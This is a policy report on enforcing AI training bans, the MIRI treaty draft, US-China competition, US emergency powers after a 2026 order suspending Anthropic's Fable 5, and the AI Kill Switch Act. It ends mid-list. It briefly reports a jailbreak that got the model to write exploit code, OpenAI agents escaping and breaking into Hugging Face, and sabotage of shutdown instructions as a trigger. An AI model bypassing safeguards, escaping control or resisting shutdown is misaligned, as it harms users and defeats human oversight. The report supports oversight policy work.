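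Penalties have to outweigh what a developer could gain. At $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so a fine of that size would only double the cost. If a company expected to earn $100 million from an illegal model and had a one in four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. Courts cannot collect that much from a start-up with no assets. Seizing the chips would work better against a small firm, and the prison terms in the Sanders bill would put executives at personal risk. Rewards for whistleblowers would raise the chance of detection, because dozens of employees may know about a large run.

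### How much hardware breaks the ban

The number of chips a regulator can safely leave unmonitored depends on how long they would take to cross the threshold:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second for each chip)

One H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would take about 29 days.

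| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | Two ordinary servers |
| 100 | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years | Fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months | Satellites find most sites that nobody has hidden |
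| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Difficult to conceal |

Training could take less time than this. H100s work about twice as fast in a shorter number format that developers now use for training, and a skilled team might reach 50 per cent of the rated speed. On those assumptions, 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five.

The same formula can be rearranged to give a hardware limit for any breakout time a government chooses. In Gladstone's example, a breakout time of 18 months to train a GPT-4 equivalent implied a limit of about 1,100 H100s. Under the faster assumptions, about 450 chips could do it in that time. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 1,100 would fall to about 370 after one year and 120 after two. The limit has to cover all the unmonitored chips that one developer controls, since a developer with three clusters of 500 could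 use them together.

Some proposals limit the speed of a cluster directly. Andrea Miotti's 2023 treaty draft banned training above 10^24 FLOP. A 2025 plan, on which he was lead author, raised that threshold to 10^27 FLOP and required licences from 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the plan also caps a cluster at 10^19 operations a second, the full rated speed of about 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of that speed, the largest permitted cluster would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

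The table also shows that a lower threshold is harder to enforce. Under a ban at 10^26 FLOP, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to break the law, so inspectors could concentrate on sites ten times as large. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the same site could break the law in a month, so the government would have to search for much smaller sites.

### Ways around a ban

Satellite images can help with only part of this search. In one test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. The sample was small, but smaller data centres are harder to recognise. One with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size, while one with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hotel or hospital. Electricity records have a similar weakness,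 because factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

These results are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. If an owner is hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think investigators could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They expect roughly one million chips to remain unaccounted for, and they use that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose, since a million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days, but it would shrink as more owners were identified through a register.

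A developer might also spread one training run over many small sites. The sites would have to exchange data constantly over slow connections, leaving their chips idle much of the time, but researchers are steadily reducing the amount of data that has to be exchanged. With no such delay, 63 sites with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. The sites would be too small to spot by satellite, but officials might find them by checking sales records for buyers acting together, if the law made sellers report who was buying.

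A company could train abroad to avoid a national ban. The ban can cover the country's own companies and citizens wherever they work, and it can forbid anyone from selling a model in the country if it was trained above the threshold. Neither rule would stop a foreign firm that didn't need to sell there. The home government would also have little ability to inspect a data centre abroad, so it would depend on the host country for evidence.

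Secret state projects are the hardest to catch, because the government that should be enforcing the ban would be hiding the violation. It could exempt its own sites from inspection and threaten employees who talked. Foreign intelligence services would then be the main check. They might well notice a project with thousands of staff and a new power supply, but they could miss a small team with a few hundred chips.

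### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic, has written the most detailed plan for extending a ban across borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, modelled largely on arms-control treaties, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

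The agreement has separate rules for new models and for those that existed before it took effect:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Any model, above 10^24 FLOP in total | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The limit on further training exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not recall the copies, but they could stop people from making large improvements to them. The definition of FLOP is stricter than the one in Miotti and Wasil's treaty draft, which counted 32-bit operations. Developers would have to count every operation in whatever format they used, or the 16-bit equivalent if that was higher.

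Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster faster than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Speed would be measured in H100-equivalents, so the rule would also cover other makers' chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than most hobbyists could afford. Countries would submit a register of these clusters, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction.

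Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models under supervision. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Officials would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. Members would not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

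The limits on research are the most unusual part. They cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as better AI chips and training across scattered sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To enforce the limits, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so they think tracking a significant share of the leading researchers may be feasible. Many people who accept limits on hardware would object to a government monitoring scientists who had broken no law.

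An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could make new decisions only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body that runs inspections and updates the thresholds. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

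An earlier draft of the training rules, published as *Article IV*, was more permissive. A developer could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline. Two-thirds of the Council could approve exceptions to the ban. The later text requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for every run above 10^22 FLOP, and either country can veto an exception. A Chinese inspector could therefore block an American university's training run a hundredth the size of the forbidden ones. The later rules make cheating harder, but each rival could use them to obstruct the other. Either could also keep the ban in place indefinitely by refusing to raise the thresholds.

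A country's main remedy would be to leave, which requires 12 months' notice under the terms in MIRI's *Summary*. During that year, the other members could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A country accused of cheating would have five days to answer. If its answer did not satisfy the others, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Because the terms allow such attacks, a mistaken accusation against a nuclear power could start a war.

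MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests that the two countries start by promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure and by tracking chips at home. They would then open direct lines between officials, notify each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together, before finally adopting binding limits.

### What could defeat the agreement

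Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but they also describe how it could fail. They worry most about better training methods. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so inspectors would have to search for clusters a third as large each year to maintain the same control. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below two after two years. The research limits are meant to slow this progress, but a few people with ordinary computers could secretly work on a new approach to AI.

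Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Inspectors would see steady progress coming and could tighten the limits in time, but they might have no warning of a single invention of that size.

The agreement also depends on existing models being too weak to do much AI research. Inspectors can check fairly easily whether chips are training a new model, but checking what a finished model is working on is much harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the day were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. Less than a year later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned that their companies could be close to automating AI research. A government that adopted the text now would probably also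 need to monitor how companies use their models, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive.

Hidden chips are another weakness. The limit is 16 H100s, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether investigators could find sites with 1,000 chips, and that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Investigators would find small clusters mainly through sales records and informers. Scher and colleagues accept this because 16 chips would take years to reach the banned amount of compute, but that argument fails if someone combines many such clusters.

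Inspection would not stop a government that broke the agreement openly. If it expelled the inspectors and took over a site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, which leaves little time for sanctions to work. Destroying the world's AI chips would give other countries years to respond, perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against it because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use.

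The most immediate obstacle is political. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement, they acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

### Would a national ban hand China the lead?

Without an agreement, a country has to decide whether to restrict its own developers first. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, according to a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). MIRI's researchers partly agree, having estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. After that, the ban would no longer hold back the world's most capable models, and Americans would have given up their lead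 for little added safety.

That estimate assumes Chinese companies would keep up their pace. Lifland and colleagues expect them to slow down too, because American companies would have less capable models to distil from and fewer advances to steal. Suppose the American lead is six months and a ban stops American progress entirely. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, they would draw level after six months and be a year and a half ahead at the end of a two-year ban. At half speed, they would draw level after a year and finish six months ahead. At a quarter of their usual speed, they would only just draw level as the ban ended.

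In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead of a few months is worth little if China can erase it overnight by stealing a model's weights. American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against theft by a state, and a slower pace would give them time to improve their security. Parrack thinks the more durable advantage is in chips, where the United States leads by about nine to one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the ratio nearer five to one in 2024, with 75 per cent of advanced AI chips in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

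American companies split the country's chips among themselves, so the leading laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, because research speed grows more slowly than compute. The rest of the American advantage is that the United States can run more AI systems. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). Parrack concedes that the advantage could shrink if China pooled its chips while American companies did not, or if export controls failed.

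This is a good argument for pacing, but it supports a compute-threshold ban less well. Under Parrack's version of pacing, laboratories keep doing research with part of their compute, and the country with more chips can still set the speed. A ban stops American companies from using those chips for the largest training runs, where the advantage counts most. If it applied at 10^25 FLOP, a Chinese company with 10,000 H100s could exceed the largest legal American run in little more than a month. The United States could still run many more copies of its existing models than China could of its own, but the American models would gradually become inferior to China's.

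China might not try to race ahead during an American ban. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to put AI to practical use. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind in models while moving faster on robots, drones and other applications. If that is right, Chinese companies are less likely to rush to build the models that the ban forbids. But the strategy suits a country that expects to be behind, and China's leaders could change it once they had a chance to be first.

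A domestic ban could also precede a treaty rather than replace one. Lifland and colleagues had earlier published a scenario in which international coordination came first, but by August 2026 they thought it might be better to begin with rules at home and expand them. A government that already inspects its own data centres can bring working inspection methods to negotiations, but it has less to trade if it has already stopped developing advanced AI. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* accepts that America can slow down, provided it seriously pursues restraint from China in return.

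The United States and China would have trouble agreeing on terms. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed already see American talk of slowing down as a way to contain their country. Anthropic has called for tighter limits on China's access to computing power and for action against distillation, to secure a commanding lead for democracies by 2028. Such controls would make a unilateral slowdown less risky for Americans, but they would also confirm the suspicion that makes China reluctant to join.

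Those controls are uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American policy as split between bargaining with China over chips and enforcing the limits firmly, with a middle course the most likely result. Sellers have strong reasons to resist the limits. The Chinese market is "massively lucrative", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), which was prompted by a scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

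Much of this disagreement is about facts that governments could investigate, most usefully how much Chinese progress depends on American models. If American companies shut off most distillation and Chinese models fell further behind over the following year, Lifland and colleagues would be largely right. If the gap stayed the same instead, Johnson's objection would be much stronger.

Knowing the size of China's largest training runs would also help legislators decide how long a ban should last. If Chinese developers already had the chips to exceed an American threshold and were using them, a unilateral ban would soon stop making the world safer. If smuggling and domestic production still left them short of chips, the ban could last longer before that happened. Intelligence agencies may know how large these runs are, but legislators would need to see at least a summary before they voted.

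China's willingness to accept limits is easier to test directly. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Each government could let the other spend a month inspecting one of its large data centres and trying to identify which chips were training models. A Chinese refusal would be discouraging, though it might reflect fear of espionage more than an intention to race for advanced AI.

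Legislators who are unsure about a national ban could make it conditional. The threshold might rise automatically if officials found that a foreign developer had trained a model above it, and the ban might last longer if China adopted a matching limit. The law would have to specify how strong the evidence must be and who would judge it, since companies that wanted the ban lifted would readily claim a Chinese breakthrough on weak evidence.

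## Finding out what the executive can already order

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

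Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used rules written to control exports. Anyone drafting emergency powers needs to know whether those or other existing rules would be enough.

### What prompted the order and what ended it

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

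The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, that officials had given only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain their concern.

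Anthropic later tested several older, weaker models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, switching off Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

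The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models, provide staff and computing power for joint testing, and warn it promptly of serious new bypasses.

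On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what criteria would end the restriction, who would decide, and whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before imposing the restriction. The controls ended through negotiation, so other developers cannot tell from the outcome what would trigger a similar order or lift it.

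### Export controls

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It usually does so through published rules, but it can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. In August 2022, such a letter immediately stopped Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence, according to the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. These letters are fast because they need no public notice. Kessler said they also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

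Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation and notice process that the same section requires. The other provision covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person, including those with no link to military intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented, although the department sends such letters fairly regularly.

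More basically, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. A customer sends a prompt and receives a reply, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreign remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law already covered such access.

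Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so giving them access amounts to giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to working out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, which is also possible but laborious. The regulations do not count sharing that runnable version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein still thought the government's authority was at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as code for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology.

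No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

Even on the broadest reading, export controls apply only to dealings with foreigners. They could not stop an American company from training a model with American staff or selling it to American customers. The June order shut down Fable 5 in the United States only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. A company that verified nationality could comply with the same order and keep serving Americans. An order could disrupt training by excluding foreign researchers, but Rozenshtein points out that the company might need those people to fix the fault. Published software is also generally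 exempt, so the controls could not recall an open-weight model.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the law behind most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

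A president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop an American company from selling a hostile state access to its AI models. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on IEEPA for a plan to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who trained large models. But the law exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

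It is also poorly suited to an accident that starts in the United States. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the threat came from a test inside an American laboratory. A president would have struggled to show that the threat originated abroad, even if some of the property involved had foreign investors.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in February 2026. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the nine justices held that the power to "regulate" importation does not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two others also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it hands over a power of great economic and political importance. They wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

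The statement about emergencies therefore lacks a majority, but both approaches count against an order that applies an old law to something its words don't clearly cover. Ordinary sanctions are safer because the law expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" foreign transactions.

The tariff case also shows that a legally doubtful order can stay in force for months while it is challenged in court. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An AI company that challenged a shutdown order might likewise have to obey it for months.

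### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act applies directly to companies' work inside the country. Congress passed it during the Korean War to secure supplies for the military and has since widened its definition of national defence to cover many other emergencies. The act lets the president collect information from companies, a power Biden's order used to require developers to report on large training runs. It also lets the government require companies to fill its orders first and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary.

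The Institute for Law & AI's memo explains how a president might use the allocation power to hold back AI development. Officials could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions, or order developers that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. Either measure would affect domestic training, and the second comes close to a temporary ban. The institute thought such an aggressive use unlikely, and presidents have barely used the power in decades.

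Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act to increase production. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for using it to subsidise favoured industries. In October the Trump administration turned to the act to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government had a reasonable argument for changing the terms on which Anthropic sold an existing model. It had a weaker one for forcing the company to retrain the model, because the act does not clearly cover products a company doesn't already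 make.

An order to stop work would be even further from the act's usual purpose, and the company would surely raise the major questions doctrine. Even the reporting duty was controversial. The Mercatus Center argued that parts of Biden's order went beyond the act, although the Institute for Law & AI found the main public objections weak. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, before any court had ruled on it. A Lawfare analysis of possible grounds for mandatory government reviews of AI models called the act an unlikely basis for a stable system.

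A less coercive part of the act may be more useful. It lets competing companies, with the president's approval, make voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives them a legal defence against antitrust suits. The institute suggests that laboratories could use it to agree on a pause, or on how fast to scale up their training runs. This would remove one legal obstacle to the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November, but an agreement would not bind a company that declined to join.

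### Section 706 of the Communications Act

People sometimes call section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 an internet kill switch. In 2010 a Senate committee wrote that it allowed the president to take over wire communications and shut down a network, according to *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office. The section sets different conditions for radio and for wires (govinfo, *Title 47—Telecommunications*).

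In any national emergency, the president may shut down radio stations, as well as any device that emits radio-frequency radiation and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. A lawyer could argue that servers qualify because computers emit some radiation, but data centres are not used for navigation. The power to close wire communication facilities fits a data centre's internet connections much better, but the president may use it only in a war or under threat of war, so it would not cover an ordinary AI accident.

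Cutting those connections could help contain an escaped agent, but it would not stop a training run, because the chips inside the building could still exchange data. A company that defied the order would in most cases face a fine of at most $5,000, roughly the cost of renting 100 H100 chips for a day at $2 per chip per hour, although individuals could go to prison for a year. President Roosevelt issued an order on the control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but no president has tried to apply the section to AI.

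### European powers and American voluntary testing

The European Union has a more explicit power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

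The Commission can first open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip this step in urgent cases. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the Commerce Department's letter.

The European law therefore provides the intermediate steps that Lutnick lacked. However, it applies to models on the European market and does not clearly cover one that a company is still training or using only for its own research. And if the Commission made a developer withdraw a model in Europe, the developer could still run it elsewhere.

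Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily let federal agencies test a new model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users. The White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out, but ten days later the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily, so the arrangement is less voluntary than it looks. OpenAI complained that the government reviews of its model were not sustainable, according to Axios.

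Advance testing did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. They knew that some attacks would still succeed, but governments and developers had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass had to be to justify withdrawing the model.

| Power | Training at home | Use at home | Foreign dealings |
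|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Only by excluding foreign staff | Only by foreign nationals | Yes, if remote access is an export |
| IEEPA | Only with a foreign interest and a threat from abroad | Same limits | Yes, except informational materials |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by redirecting chips or work | Perhaps, by redirecting services | Not its purpose |
| Section 706 | No | By cutting connections, in war or under threat of war | Same limits |
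| EU AI Act | Not clearly | Yes, once a model is on the market | Covers foreign developers that sell in Europe |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | No | Testing before release, by consent | Same |

### The case for new emergency powers

The table shows that the American government has no clear power to stop a company from training a model, or using one internally, inside the United States. This gap matters more than the confusion over Fable 5, because the July and September escapes at OpenAI both involved models the company was running internally. OpenAI halted the work itself, but if it had refused, officials would have had to try an untested reading of the Defense Production Act while the agents were still loose.

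Congress could not grant this authority during an incident. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act five months before Commerce needed that authority, and the bill was still pending in June. The September escape lasted about two and a half hours, and officials can act that quickly only with powers the legislature has already granted.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the questions to Lutnick, argues that improvised orders also do needless damage. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) writes that in June Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a slowdown first and a shutdown only as a last resort.

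The government's order in June did real damage. Anthropic said that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argued that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, urged Europeans not to see it as a deliberate attempt to cut them off, but European customers lost access whatever the motive. With graduated powers, officials could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique, or to suspend only the model's security work, while they examined the evidence.

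Lieu compares the bill to existing powers to recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. The comparison supports a power to withdraw a model from sale, but gives less support for a power over a model that escapes before it is sold. Lieu also cites polling in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their models down, though voters could support that requirement without wanting the government to decide when a model is shut down.

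Anthropic also supports some kind of statute, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise concluded that Congress should set the standards if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off.

### The case for existing powers and better preparation

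Opponents of new powers can argue from the same events that the government needed better judgment in June more than it needed another power. Lutnick's letter took two models offline within hours, without any new law, and after 18 days the company had a better filter and the government had a promise of earlier access. When Republican Keith Self raised the idea of scrutinising the bureau's policies at the July hearing, Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and that this is not a national security crisis.

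Anthropic is already working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for bypasses. The scale would rate how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability because weaker models could do the same work. If officials had agreed to the scale beforehand, they might have asked for a new filter and left the model running.

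The government also has slower tools for companies that behave badly over months. It can attach safety conditions to federal contracts, and the Federal Trade Commission has won settlements that required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition. Though aimed at export controls, their argument favours permanent rules over emergency orders.

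All of these measures would make emergencies rarer, but none would force a company to stop a dangerous training run immediately. Whether that matters depends on how often developers would refuse to stop. So far, the large laboratories have generally halted work on their own when they found a serious fault, and Anthropic obeyed an order it considered mistaken.

But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If that is right, a binding order worked where a request had failed. Anthropic may also have been right to refuse, since its tests suggest the danger was small. A binding power matters most when a company and the government disagree about the facts. A new statute would therefore need a faster and fairer way to examine the evidence than Anthropic got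 in June, or it would mainly make mistaken orders easier to issue.

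## Drafting the power: trigger, decision-maker and orders

The main American attempt at such a statute is the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The fifteen-page bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue shutdown orders, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defence arm.

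In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the newly elected members take their seats in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will lapse and Lieu would have to reintroduce it. He would be in a stronger position to do so, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and their party will control the House.

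Several groups that campaign on AI risk support the bill, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). One is the AI Policy Network, whose president, Mark Beall, co-wrote the Gladstone plan.

### Whom the Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has two financial tests. First, the technology must be an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Second, the company must operate the technology, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

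The revenue test exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a firm's models are. A company with $400 million in sales, or none at all, could lose control of a very capable model as easily as a larger rival could, and the Secretary would have no power to act.

The Act is also unclear about which revenue counts. If the $500 million must come from the model itself, every new model would be outside the Act until at least the January after its launch. Claude Fable 5, for example, went on sale on 9 June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If revenue from all of a company's large models counts, the leading developers would be covered as soon as they launched a new one. The sponsors presumably meant the second interpretation, and could make that clear by adding a few words.

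The bill is also unclear about whether it covers models that a company has not released. Broadband Breakfast describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties, but the bill applies that condition to the company. A qualifying company must be able to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity", which a court could read to include a model used only internally. The bill should expressly include unreleased models, since they were involved in OpenAI's escapes in both July and September.

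The bill may not cover developers that only publish open-weight models for download, because they do not clearly offer a hosted service. CISA could change this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, taking into account how developers make weights available. These updates help the law keep up with the technology, but they also let CISA decide which companies face large daily fines.

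### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events qualifies, provided it happens outside testing:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
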